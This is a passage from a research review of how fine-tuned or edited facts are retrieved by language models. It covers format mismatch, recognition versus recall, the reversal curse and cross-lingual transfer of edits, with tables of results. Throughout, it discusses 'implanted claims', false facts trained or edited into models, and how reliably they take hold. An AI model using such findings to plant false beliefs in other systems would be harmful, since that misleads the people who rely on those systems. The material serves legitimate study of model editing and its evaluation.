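The swaps show what blocks retrieval once the model has learned a fact, but not why earlier practice prevents the block. Comparing the two models suggests a reason. In both, the states for the statement and the list entry start out similar, but they diverge in the later layers of the statement-only model and stay much closer in the five-form model. The five-form model should therefore be able to retrieve new facts learned from statements when given the list entry, because it reaches a similar state from either format.

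Jang and colleagues tested this idea by imitating the effect of practice. They trained the statement-only model on the same new statements as before, but while it processed each one, they usually added a vector to the state just before the answer. The vector moved that state towards the one the model would have had for a list entry, a label or a question. They computed the vectors from other facts, so no new capital appeared in any of those forms. After training, they tested the model without the vectors.

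The vectors raised accuracy on the prompt "The capital of X:" from 2.4% to 94.3%, although they were built without that prompt's own state. Random vectors of the same length raised it to only 10.0%. The model still answered the training phrasing correctly 99.5% of the time.

The test form was again similar to the others, since the list entry, the label and the question also end in a colon. Even so, the intervention did better than writing 50 of the new facts in the five request forms, which gave 71.8% on the same test. This result shows that a model's state when it learns a fact affects which requests can later retrieve it.

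### How far the result reaches

Jang and colleagues found the gap in all three of the other models they tested, though its size varied. The table gives accuracy on the list entry. The last column shows the statement-only model's accuracy after they repaired it by adding its own average difference r, without retraining.

| Model | Statement-only | Five-form | Statement-only, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
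| Pythia-410M | 0.0% | 97.7% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.0% | 99.7% | 91.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.8% | 99.7% | 97.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.3% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

Qwen2.5-1.5B is the exception. It retrieved most of the new capitals from the list entry without any special practice, probably because its original training had taught it to treat lists and sentences alike. Its mechanism also looks less simple. Removing the single direction from the repair vector still left 94.4% accuracy, so other parts of the state must also support retrieval. The state from "The weather today is" worked in every layer tested, but in the Pythia models it stopped working after a few layers.

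Shifting the state during training also raised accuracy on "The capital of X:", from 26.6% to 90.4% in Pythia-1.4B and from 48.2% to 99.3% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. But a random shift raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy to 72.2%, so some of the benefit may come simply from varying the state, which would keep the model from tying a fact to one exact state.

The result also held for other kinds of fact. When Pythia-410M learned capitals, currencies, populations, founders and birth years together, the statement-only version retrieved at most 3.8% of each of the first four kinds from the list entry. It retrieved 34.4% of the birth years, perhaps because a year is more likely to follow a colon. The version with practice retrieved at least 97% of every kind.

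None of these models has more than about 1.5 billion weights, and none had been trained to follow instructions. The facts were mostly invented and fitted into short templates, so a model that failed usually had no older answer to give instead. If the new fact changed a real country's capital, the old capital would compete with the new one, and repairing the context state might bring back either. Jang and colleagues say that larger models, different original training and instruction tuning could change the effect, and that the context state does not explain every failure of recall.

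### Learning from documents, answering questions

Larger models show a similar gap when they learn from ordinary documents and are then asked about them. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, trained Llama-2 models with 7 and 70 billion weights on the opening sections of 256 Wikipedia articles about films from 2023. By the end of training, the smaller model predicted every token of the articles with near certainty, but it answered only 27.6% of the questions about them correctly.

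The usual next step is to train the model on questions and answers so that it can use information from its earlier training. Jiang and colleagues did this with a separate set of practice articles and questions. They found that this practice helped far more when it came before training on the new articles. They tested the model on questions about the films in the new articles and counted only exact matches as correct.

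| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| New articles only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| All articles, then practice questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Practice questions, then new articles | 28.6% | 49.7% |
| All articles and practice questions mixed | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Practice questions mixed with their articles, then new articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| No training, article supplied in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

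The 7B model reached 48.1% when it was trained first on the practice questions alone and then on those questions mixed with their articles. Forgetting does not explain why late practice did so little, because the score was practically the same (30.2%) when Jiang and colleagues kept the new articles in the training mix during the question stage.

The order within the practice stage also mattered. The 7B model later answered 38.2% of the questions about new films when all repetitions of a practice question came before its article, but only 27.2% when they came after, which was no better than with no practice. The benefit of practice also carried over to other subjects. A model that had practised on topics other than film scored 36.9% on the film questions, against 23.6% with the usual order.

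This agrees with the two-stage experiment on timing but differs on what the practice must contain. For Pythia-410M, labels with false capitals were enough. For the 7B model here, questions without their articles added only one point. The likely reason is that these documents are harder to learn from. Every sentence in the invented statements about capitals named its country, whereas Jiang and colleagues give the example of an article on *Oppenheimer* that says "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" without repeating the film's title. Practice with a question paired with its article can show a model how such a sentence relates to the film, but practice with questions alone cannot.

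Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, examined the internals of models that had learned in different orders. They trained three models with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters on invented biographies of 10,000 people and on questions about half of them. One version of each model learned the biographies before the questions, and the other learned both together. Both versions reproduced the biographies and answered the questions they had trained on, but the version that learned both together did better by more than 38 percentage points on questions about the other half of the people.

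To find out where the facts got lost, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read a person's details from the model's state near the end of a question. They then applied the same classifier to the state just before the same detail in the biography. Their measure of failed retrieval is

(A_bio − A_question) / A_bio

where A is the classifier's accuracy on each kind of state. If it read 80% of birth cities from the biographies but only 20% from the questions (invented numbers), the measure would be 0.75: three quarters of the stored cities would be out of reach of the question. The measure was high after training in sequence and low after mixed training. For one kind of detail, 76% of people had closely matching states in the biography and the question after mixed training, compared with 20% after training in sequence.

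This is similar to the matching context states in the five-form model, but it was found in larger models with a different method. It is weaker evidence of cause, because a classifier only reads a state, while a swap changes what the model does. Zhang and colleagues add a link to context reliance. After training in sequence, the model's state in a biography depended on all the preceding text, whereas after mixed training it depended mainly on the person's name and the kind of detail, which also appear in a question.

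A mismatch between training and query formats is only part of the explanation. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 models on facts written as articles, question-and-answer pairs or worked reasoning problems, with about the same amount of text per fact. Accuracy was generally higher when the test resembled the training format. But models trained on question-and-answer pairs filled gaps in articles better than models trained on articles did, while training on articles brought no such benefit for questions.

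Zhao and colleagues have no full explanation for this asymmetry. Brevity alone is unlikely to explain it, since *FictionalQA* (2025) found that training on bare, structured lists of invented facts improved question answering less than training on varied documents. Question-and-answer pairs also prepared the Gemini models poorly for problems in which a fact was only one step in the reasoning. Training on worked reasoning problems was better for those, but the models then did somewhat worse on direct questions.

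### Recognising an answer and producing it

Unlike all the requests so far, a multiple-choice or yes-or-no question supplies the answer, so the model only has to recognise it. Suppose that after "The capital of Velloria is" a half-trained model gives "Osk" a probability of 5% and some other invented name 8%. It will write the other name. But 5% is far more than it would give most names, and that may be enough for it to answer "yes" when asked whether the capital is Osk.

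Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tracked both abilities during training. They fine-tuned eight models on 150 invented facts, each written as ten paraphrased sentences. The models had 3 to 14 billion weights and included a small and a larger one from each of four families. At every pass through the data, the researchers asked the models an open question about each fact, a yes-or-no question proposing the right answer, and a yes-or-no question proposing a wrong one. The last question matters because a model that always answers "yes" would otherwise seem to know the facts.

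In every model family, the models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. For part of the training, they judged answers well above chance but produced almost none of the facts themselves. More training usually closed this gap, though never for the smallest Phi-4 model. The gap reopened when Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts. Production collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

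Models can also recall facts from ordinary training in one query format and not in another. After fine-tuning on a specialised subject, a model in *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) dropped from 65.0% to 44.0% on TriviaQA, a set of open questions, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. The multiple-choice tests cover different facts from TriviaQA, so the comparison is only suggestive. Davidson and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right final score for basketball games from around 2013 50% of the time. When they proposed a score, the model accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

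Their most important result for implanted claims comes from an experiment in which they taught the models an invented fact, then continued training on the same sentences with a different answer. The models almost always gave the new answer to open-ended questions, but accepted both answers when asked about each separately. The new training text contained no statement that the old answer was false.

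A model edited to give Calgary instead of Ottawa as Canada's capital might therefore answer an open question with Calgary and agree that Calgary is the capital, but also agree that Ottawa is. It is unclear whether this would happen with a fact this familiar, because both answers in the experiment were invented and learned through fine-tuning. A yes-or-no test should still ask about the old answer, and about a third city to catch a model that agrees with everything. A natural example suggests that a tendency to agree doesn't fully explain why models accept wrong answers. When asked which song held a given place in the American charts in a given week, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting the song that held it a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random top-ten song.

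Editing methods work better in some of these formats than in others. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected about 2,000 questions that each of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights had answered wrongly, and edited in the right answers. They then tested the same facts with rephrased, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions. GRACE was among the best methods on the original questions, but models edited with it did worse than before the edit on every other type. Averaged over the types, only placing the new fact in the prompt helped more than slightly, while fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT either improved performance slightly or made it worse.

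Huang and colleagues chose facts on which the unedited models failed the original question, but those models still got some of these other questions right. A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly after an edit may therefore have been able to answer it before. The score in each format should be compared with the score in that format before the edit.

Many evaluations do not allow this comparison between formats. *CaseEdit* (2025), a test of edits to everyday knowledge, uses only multiple-choice questions, each with the old answer, the new answer and three unrelated options. A model that guesses will be right 20% of the time, and one that chooses correctly may still be unable to produce the answer unprompted by options. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tests false facts implanted with synthetic documents in both multiple-choice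 and open questions, but averages the two scores with a third measure. Even if only the two formats were averaged, a model that scores 90% on multiple choice and 30% on open questions would get the same result as one that scores 60% on both.

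## Why does training on "A is B" not teach "B is A"?

Models lose some accuracy on an implanted claim when a question about it is reworded, and they can lose nearly all of it when the question's layout changes. They almost always lose nearly all of it when the question reverses the claim. A model trained on "The capital of Velloria is Osk" may name the capital every time and still do no better than chance when asked which country has Osk as its capital.

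Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave this failure its name. They had GPT-4 invent celebrities with descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. For 30 celebrities, every training sentence put the name before the description. For another 30, the description came first. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements can be turned round. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases per order. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on all of this and tested it with new wordings. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave exactly the right answer this often:

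| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

Berglund and colleagues tested whether models had learned the reversed fact too weakly for it to show in their answers, by comparing the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in twelve training runs across four model sizes. Changing the training settings, using a dataset of 40,000 sentences or switching to Llama-1 didn't help either. But when they put the statement in the prompt, after a few worked examples, GPT-3 reversed it at least 96% of the time at every size.

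"The Reversal Curse" also tests GPT-4 on real facts. When asked for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, GPT-4 named a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for each parent's child, with ten attempts per pair and one success enough, it named the celebrity for only 33% of these pairs, all of which it had already produced in the other direction. This is weaker evidence than the paper's fine-tuning experiment because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training text. GPT-4 may also have learned to avoid questions about private individuals, but Llama-1 models without such training showed the same gap.

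Those results are for 2023 models, but later models have done no better in fine-tuning tests. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the celebrity experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and got near-zero accuracy in the reverse direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, got the same result from Gemma-3 4B with ordinary training. Neither model is close to today's strongest, and neither experiment measures how well a large model reverses facts from its original training, where common facts usually occur in both orders.

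### Two different probabilities

Next-token training on "The capital of Velloria is Osk" raises

p(Osk | "The capital of Velloria is")

while the reverse question depends on

p(Velloria | "Osk is the capital of")

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* that training on text where a always precedes b improves p(b|a), the probability of b given a, but not p(a|b). The model also practises predicting "Velloria", but only from "The capital of", before "Osk" has appeared, so it never has to predict "Velloria" from "Osk".

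In probability theory the two are connected by Bayes' rule:

p(a|b) = p(b|a) × p(a) / p(b)

Suppose a person knows of 1,000 invented countries and 1,000 invented capitals, considers every pairing equally likely, and then learns that Velloria's capital is Osk. If they keep their probabilities consistent but still treat every capital as equally likely for the other 999 countries, their probability that a country is Velloria, given that its capital is Osk, rises from 0.1% to about 50%. It rises to 100% if they also know that no two countries share a capital. A language model computes the probability in each direction by running a different prompt through its weights, rather than from a shared table of pairs, and training has corrected only the probability of Osk given Velloria.

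Berglund and colleagues suggest that the training step that makes "Osk" more likely may change the model's representation of Velloria so that it leads to Osk. Nothing in that step rewards a matching change to the representation of Osk. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model, in which one block of a weight matrix maps the first entities to the second and another block maps the second back to the first. Training on forward statements alone updates the first block and leaves the other at exactly zero, so the right answer to a reverse question has no advantage over a wrong one.

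Berglund and colleagues argue that the failure is one of prediction as well as logic, so it matters even if a text predictor need not be logical. People vary the order of their sentences, so a text that states a fact in one order makes it more likely that another text states it in the reverse order. A good predictor would learn that pattern and assign the reversed sentence a higher probability.

Lv and colleagues tested the explanation with GLM, a model that can learn in two ways. It can predict the next token, or it can fill in a blank using the text on both sides. If the blank covers a name, the model has to predict that name from the description after it, which is practice for the reverse question. They fine-tuned GLM on the invented celebrities in both ways, with names first:

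| Model and training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-2B, next token | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM-2B, blanks | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM-10B, next token | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-10B, blanks | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama-13B, next token | 58.7% | 0.0% |

Each GLM pair uses the same model and facts, so the difference must come from the training method. When Lv and colleagues adapted Llama to learn by filling in blanks, its reverse accuracy also rose by about 70 percentage points.

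Fine-tuning on a few dozen invented people is unlike original training, where a model reads far more varied text. Berglund and colleagues cite a separate study by Roger Grosse and others that addresses this gap by estimating how much individual training texts contributed to the answers of models with up to 52 billion weights. Texts that mentioned the two entities in the same order as the question contributed far more than texts that reversed them.

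People also find it harder to recall things backward, such as the alphabet. But Berglund and colleagues know of no case in which people fail as completely as these models do.

### Which facts can be turned round

A failed reversal counts against a model only if the reverse question has a definite answer. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) sorts relations by how many subjects and objects they can pair. "Is the capital of" is one-to-one, so the reverse question has one answer. "Developed" is one-to-many because Apple developed many products, but the reverse question still has one answer because only Apple developed the iPhone. "Was written by" is many-to-one. *The Trial* has one author, but "Kafka wrote" has many correct continuations, so a model that answers *The Castle* is not wrong. Many-to-many relations have the same problem.

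An open reverse question therefore works only when each object belongs to only one subject. For other relations, the reversed statement still follows (Kafka did write *The Trial*), but a tester has to state it and ask whether it is true. The prompt "Calgary is the capital of" is straightforward, but the question about celebrities' parents is harder to score because a mother may have several children, which is why Berglund and colleagues allowed ten attempts.

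### Edits that work in one direction

Xu and colleagues, whose paper first appeared as *Untying the Reversal Curse* and now covers newer models, built a dataset called BAKE to test edits in reverse. One edit makes the model continue "Paris is the capital of" with "England". Asked for the capital of England, the model should then answer "Paris". Xu and colleagues kept only edits where the model had given the original answer, here "London", so every edit had an older fact to displace. They also asked a yes-or-no version of the reverse question. These are the results for LLaMA-3 8B:

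| Method | Trained prompt | Reverse question | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.4% | 0.3% | 9.4% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 0.2% | 34.9% |
| MEMIT | 97.7% | 0.2% | 28.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.5% | 0.9% | 30.2% |
| WISE | 98.6% | 4.1% | 41.2% |
| IKE | 98.0% | 51.8% | 76.8% |

IKE puts the new fact in the prompt, along with examples of how to use it, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Results were similar on Qwen-3 8B, where ROME scored 98.1% on the trained prompt and 0.3% in reverse, and IKE scored 48.2% in reverse.

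The yes-or-no scores are higher, but "yes" was always the right answer, so an edit that made the model more likely to say "yes" would also raise them.

On LLaMA-3 8B, most editing methods either lowered the probability of the new answer to the reverse question or left it unchanged, and the probability of the old answer hardly changed. After a ROME edit, for example, the model named Geoffrey Chaucer as the author of a Sherlock Holmes story, but when asked who wrote the story, it named Arthur Conan Doyle. This is a simple kind of reversion, in which the edit seems to have left the old reverse fact unchanged. IKE's failures were also mostly reversions, with some irrelevant answers.

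ROME's formula predicts that an edit will fail in reverse, because a question about England never produces the edited key for "Paris". The edit might still reach the reverse question in a model that reads in both directions, as diffusion language models do because they learn by filling in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) adapted ROME to two of these models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and tested them on BAKE.

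| Edit | LLaDA-8B, reverse questions | Dream-7B, reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Forward only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Forward and reverse | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Forward and reverse, fitted to many partly hidden versions | 63.2% | 83.6% |

(The unedited models score above zero here, so the figures are not comparable with those of Xu and colleagues.)

A forward edit did not change the reverse answer, so Guo and colleagues had to write a second association that starts from the new object. They also measured how strongly each kind of question activates an edit, using the same fraction that describes ROME's reach. In LLaDA-8B, paraphrases activated a forward edit at 0.61 to 0.62 of full strength, but reverse questions activated it at only 0.08. Adding a reverse association raised the figure for reverse questions to 0.56. So reading in both directions makes a reverse answer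 possible, but an edit still has to add the reverse association.

### When the answer is among the options

Multiple-choice questions seem to give different results. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities and asked about them in both directions, with and without four answer options. The results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct are typical. Scores for open questions measure word overlap with the right answer, and random guessing on the multiple-choice questions would score 25%.

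| Order in training | Question | Open | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name given, description wanted | 94.4 | 71.8% |
| Name first | Description given, name wanted | 2.7 | 78.3% |
| Description first | Name given, description wanted | 4.9 | 28.1% |
| Description first | Description given, name wanted | 86.1 | 31.4% |

On open-ended questions, the model showed the usual reversal curse. On multiple-choice questions, it could reverse facts it had learned with the name first. But on facts learned with the description first, it did little better than guessing in either direction, even on questions it answered well without options.

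Lin and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards names. When they asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer, the fact began with a name in at least 70% of cases in every condition, and in over 90% when unmodified chat models answered questions about real celebrities. One fine-tuned model had learned that the composer of the underwater symphony *Abyssal Melodies* was Uriah Hawthorne. Given four names to choose from, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed the symphony and chose him. Names also scored higher than descriptions on a measure of how much each token influenced the answer in the middle and later layers.

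Lin and colleagues take the success with name-first facts as a sign that the models understand that a person and their description are the same. A simpler reading is that the multiple-choice options let the model work from name to description. It can recall the description for each name and compare it with the one in the question, without needing a link from description to name. This would also explain why models fail with description-first facts, because they haven't learned to recall a description from a name. It remains unclear why they don't start from the description in those cases, which is the direction they learned.

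Neither longer training nor practice questions removed the bias. When Lin and colleagues trained models on description-first facts for 20 passes instead of 3, multiple-choice accuracy stayed near chance. Adding multiple-choice questions and answers about other invented people made the models better at questions about those people, but not about the original ones. Practice questions had helped other models use newly learned documents, but in those cases the practice did not have to make up for facts learned in the wrong order.

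For implanted claims, this means that a low multiple-choice score does not show that a model lacks the fact.

### The same facts in the prompt and in training

Lampinen and colleagues compared two ways of giving a model the same information. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or put the dataset into the prompt of an unchanged model, then asked the same questions. They scored answers by checking which of several candidates the model assigned the highest probability, without showing it the candidates.

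On the celebrity data, the model was almost perfect on the reversal test when its prompt contained all the training sentences. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was near zero, below the 25% expected from choosing at random among the four candidate names. Lampinen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model always preferred names it had learned to produce as completions, whatever the description. Some celebrities had appeared in both orders in training, and the model had evidently learned that their names were the ones that follow descriptions.

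The reversal curse is hard to explain as a lack of logic, because the same model can reverse a statement that appears in its prompt. Attention can presumably find the description in that statement and retrieve the name next to it. When the model has learned the statement only through fine-tuning and the prompt doesn't include it, the model must rely on weights that training adjusted for one direction.

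The gap between putting the information in the prompt and fine-tuning on it was smaller on other data. One dataset had a hundred comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The prompt still gave better results than fine-tuning on this dataset. A richer dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short documents, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. On that dataset, the model scored above chance on reversals with fine-tuning alone.

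Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model can use other facts to make up for a reversal it hasn't learned. Suppose a model learns "birds include eagles" and has to judge "eagles are a type of bird". If it has also read that eagles have wings, it can use that fact to connect eagles with birds without reversing anything. An implanted claim with many supporting details might therefore look reversible only because the model is relying on those details. This also means the near-zero results come from the hardest case, a single statement with no other facts around it.

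These experiments cover one model, and invented words may hamper it. In a preliminary test, reversing statements given in the prompt worked less well when nonsense words replaced the celebrities' names. If anything, then, the prompt's true advantage over plain fine-tuning would be larger than measured.

### Training on the reverse direction

If a model learns only the directions it is trained on, the obvious remedy is to train it on both. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write rephrasings and reversals of each training sentence, then fine-tuned on the enlarged set. On the celebrity data, this did about as well as putting everything in the prompt. The method adds the missing statements to the training data but does not remove the reversal curse itself.

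In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained on every text twice, once as usual and once with its words in reverse order, so they didn't need to write new sentences. "The capital of Velloria is Osk" becomes "Osk is Velloria of capital The", and the model has to predict "Velloria" after "Osk". They compare the reversed text to a second language, from which knowledge can carry over to ordinary English.

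Reversing a sentence word by word also scrambles the names in it. If the capital is Medicine Hat, it becomes "Hat Medicine", which is not how a question would write it. Golovneva and colleagues therefore also tried reversing the text while keeping names intact, and reversing the order of random chunks of text. They tested these methods on made-up pairs of code names, half of which appeared in both directions and half only forwards.

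| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With text reversed word by word | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| With names kept intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary training failed completely, even though half of the pairs demonstrated the rule. Training with random chunks also reached 100% once the chunks could be as long as the names.

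They then tested models on invented biographies like those Allen-Zhu and Li had used. A model with ordinary training never produced a person's full name when given all six details of their life. A model trained with reversed text that kept names intact did so 99.0% of the time, but 0.0% of the time when given only the birth date. In a reversed biography the name comes after all the details, so the model ties the name to all of them together, which is the same context reliance in the backward direction.

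With real text, the gains from reverse training were small. Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion weights from scratch and asked them about celebrities and their parents. When given the parent's name and allowed ten attempts, the best reverse-trained model named the celebrity 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a model given ordinary training with the same amount of computation. Models of this size answer few such questions correctly in either direction; both scored about 4% when asked for the parent.

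### One fact or two entries?

A model that has learned a fact in both directions might store it once and retrieve it from either direction, or it might store two separate associations. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for evidence of either after training with hidden words.

They used two forms of this training. In the first, the model sees a sentence with some words hidden and fills them in from both sides, as BERT does. The second works for ordinary left-to-right models. The training text has a copy of the sentence with a gap, followed by the complete sentence:

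1. The first copy reads "The capital of ___ is Osk".
2. The second copy reads "The capital of Velloria is Osk", and the model learns to predict each of its tokens.
3. When the model reaches "Velloria" in the second copy, "Osk" is already in the text before it. Next-token prediction now trains the step from Osk to Velloria.

Velloria is the source entity here because it comes first in the forward fact and is the answer to the reverse question. In a further experiment, Coda-Forno and colleagues again hid other words but never the source entity. In every dataset, the test facts appeared only in the forward direction, while many other facts appeared in both.

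| Dataset | Filling gaps from both sides | Copy with gaps | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple invented relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense things | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Models given standard next-token training scored near zero. The first row shows models trained from scratch. In the other two rows, the first column shows BERT-large (340 million weights) and the second shows Gemma-3 4B, so differences between those columns may come from the models rather than the training.

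In the last column, a model that never had to predict the source lost all of its ability to reverse, even though it had seen text on both sides of each gap. Seeing both sides is therefore not enough to teach reversal, which agrees with the results of forward edits in diffusion models. On the simple relations, hiding the source was nearly enough for the left-to-right model. The model that fills gaps from both sides succeeded reliably only if training hid the source in some examples and the target in others.

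Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared internal states. For 20 facts, they recorded the output of the first step of the MLPs at the point where the model was about to answer, once for the forward question and once for the reverse. They measured how far apart two such vectors x and y point:

distance = 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

If a model uses the same record to answer both questions, the two states should be closer to each other than to the states for unrelated facts. They were not clearly closer, and the state for the reverse fact stayed far from the state for the forward one in both kinds of model. However, the two states have to produce different words, "Osk" and "Velloria", so some distance would remain even if both drew on a common record earlier on.

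Two states can also be far apart and still differ in a consistent direction. A single vector was enough to make facts retrievable from a list entry in Pythia-410M, so there might be a similar one for reversal. Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the state for each reverse fact, and the states for other facts, from the state for the forward fact. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of difference apart. If reversal had a characteristic direction, the classifier should have found it.

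In the left-to-right model, it could not separate reversals from differences between unrelated facts. In the other model, it mainly confused reversals with facts about the same source. The paper contradicts itself about the overall layout. Its distance test found that the left-to-right model groups facts more strongly by subject, but its conclusion says the other model does. Either way, neither model showed a recognisable step for reversing a fact.

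The classifier can detect only linear patterns, as Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge, so it could miss a more complicated rule that leads from a forward fact to its reverse. The editing experiments change one direction and then check the other, which makes them more direct in one respect. But ROME writes to one key by design, so when a forward edit leaves the reverse answer unchanged, that is stronger evidence about the edit than about how the model stored its original facts. The best-supported conclusion is that, in the models tested so far, the two directions behave like separate entries and each needs its own training.

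Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, argue that the reversal curse comes from how a model encodes facts and is not inherent in language models. In a bilinear encoding, a matrix M represents a relation, and the number sᵀMo measures how well subject s and object o fit it. Transposing M gives the reverse relation, because oᵀMᵀs equals sᵀMo. They found that training on a dataset of related facts could produce this structure. In models that had it, reversal improved, and an edit to one fact carried over to its reverse. Edits did not carry over in models without it.

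## Does a claim taught in one language hold in others?

Claims implanted in English usually carry over to German to some extent, but hardly at all to Hindi, Urdu or Chinese. Translation is a harder test than rewording because it can change the names as well as the words around them. In German, "Canada" only becomes "Kanada", but in Chinese, both "Canada" in the question and "Calgary" in the model's answer have to be written in Chinese characters.

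### Edits between English and Chinese

Yang Xu and others introduced the problem in 2022, but they applied their method to mBERT, an older multilingual model that does not write free text. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023) studied models that do in *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. They translated 1,037 zsRE test questions into Chinese, used one language to edit new facts into four models of about 7 billion weights each, and asked about those facts in both languages.

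Of the four models, Baichuan2-7B had the best command of both English and Chinese. After ROME edits in English, it gave exactly the right answer to 59.9% of reworded English questions but only 7.5% of the Chinese ones. After edits in Chinese, it got 83.7% of the reworded Chinese questions right and 1.1% of the English ones. MEMIT edits gave similar results.

With IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt along with worked examples, the model answered 95.9% of the Chinese questions correctly from facts supplied in English. The examples may have helped by showing what an answer should look like, but the model could evidently read a fact in English and state it in Chinese. Poor Chinese therefore doesn't explain the ROME result; the edit had not given the model anything it could retrieve when asked in Chinese.

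Wang and colleagues also report that edits were less successful in Chinese than in English, which they attribute to the models' weaker Chinese. Their figures are doubtful evidence for this. With ROME on Baichuan2-7B, Chinese edits scored 19.4% on the trained question but 83.7% on Chinese rewordings of it. An edit should not score four times higher on a rewording than on the trained question itself. The low score would make more sense if the model had been asked the trained question in English.

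### Pass rates without a baseline

Verma and colleagues tested English, German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. They used CounterFact's lenient rule, so an edit passes if the new answer is more probable than the old one. They also measured how far each edit moved the model towards the new answer:

shift = log(p_new / p_old) after the edit − log(p_new / p_old) before it

The table shows English edits to Llama-3.1-8B on CounterFact.

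| Test language | AlphaEdit, passed | AlphaEdit, average shift | ROME, passed | ROME, average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.0% | 7.86 | 50.8% | 0.24 |
| German | 89.6% | 4.63 | 72.6% | 0.38 |
| Hindi | 58.7% | 0.29 | 49.6% | −0.02 |
| Urdu | 54.1% | 0.18 | 46.7% | −0.03 |
| Chinese | 57.9% | 0.16 | 33.6% | −0.20 |

AlphaEdit's pass rate of 58.7% in Hindi probably reflects almost no transfer. Verma and colleagues give no pass rates for the unedited model, and a model that can't tell which of two answers is right in Urdu would favour the new one about half the time without any edit. The shifts avoid this problem because they compare the model before and after the edit. AlphaEdit multiplied the odds of the new answer against the old one by about 2,600 in English and about 100 in German, but by only 1.2 to 1.3 in the other three languages.

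The missing baseline may also explain some cases where German beat English. On zsRE, ROME's English edits passed 82.8% of the time in German and 76.1% in English, although they moved the model less in German (0.37) than in English (0.94). The unedited model was probably already closer to the new answers in German. On CounterFact, ROME's edits did move the model more in German than in English, but they hardly worked in English. ROME had worked almost every time in the BAKE tests on LLaMA-3 8B, a closely related model. MEMIT did worse on CounterFact than ROME, passing 5.2% of the time in English and 13.0% in German, so neither method's CounterFact results are a good guide to how well a successful edit transfers.

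AlphaEdit on Gemma-3-4B doesn't fit the pattern. On CounterFact, its English edits produced large shifts in every language, from 13.8 in English to 6.1 in Chinese. But its Urdu edits shifted English by 12.8 and Urdu by only 1.9, which is hard to explain as a claim spreading from Urdu to English. An edit that made the new answers more likely regardless of the question would have a similar effect, and only a locality test could rule that out.

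Edits made directly in the test language help show whether a model can learn new claims in that language. On zsRE, ROME's English edits to Llama-3.1-8B moved the answers in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese by 0.05, 0.01 and −0.02. Edits made in those languages moved them by 1.08, 1.36 and 1.09, slightly more than English edits moved the English answers. So Llama-3.1-8B could learn new claims in all three languages, but the English edits did not carry over to them.

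### How an English update misses its target

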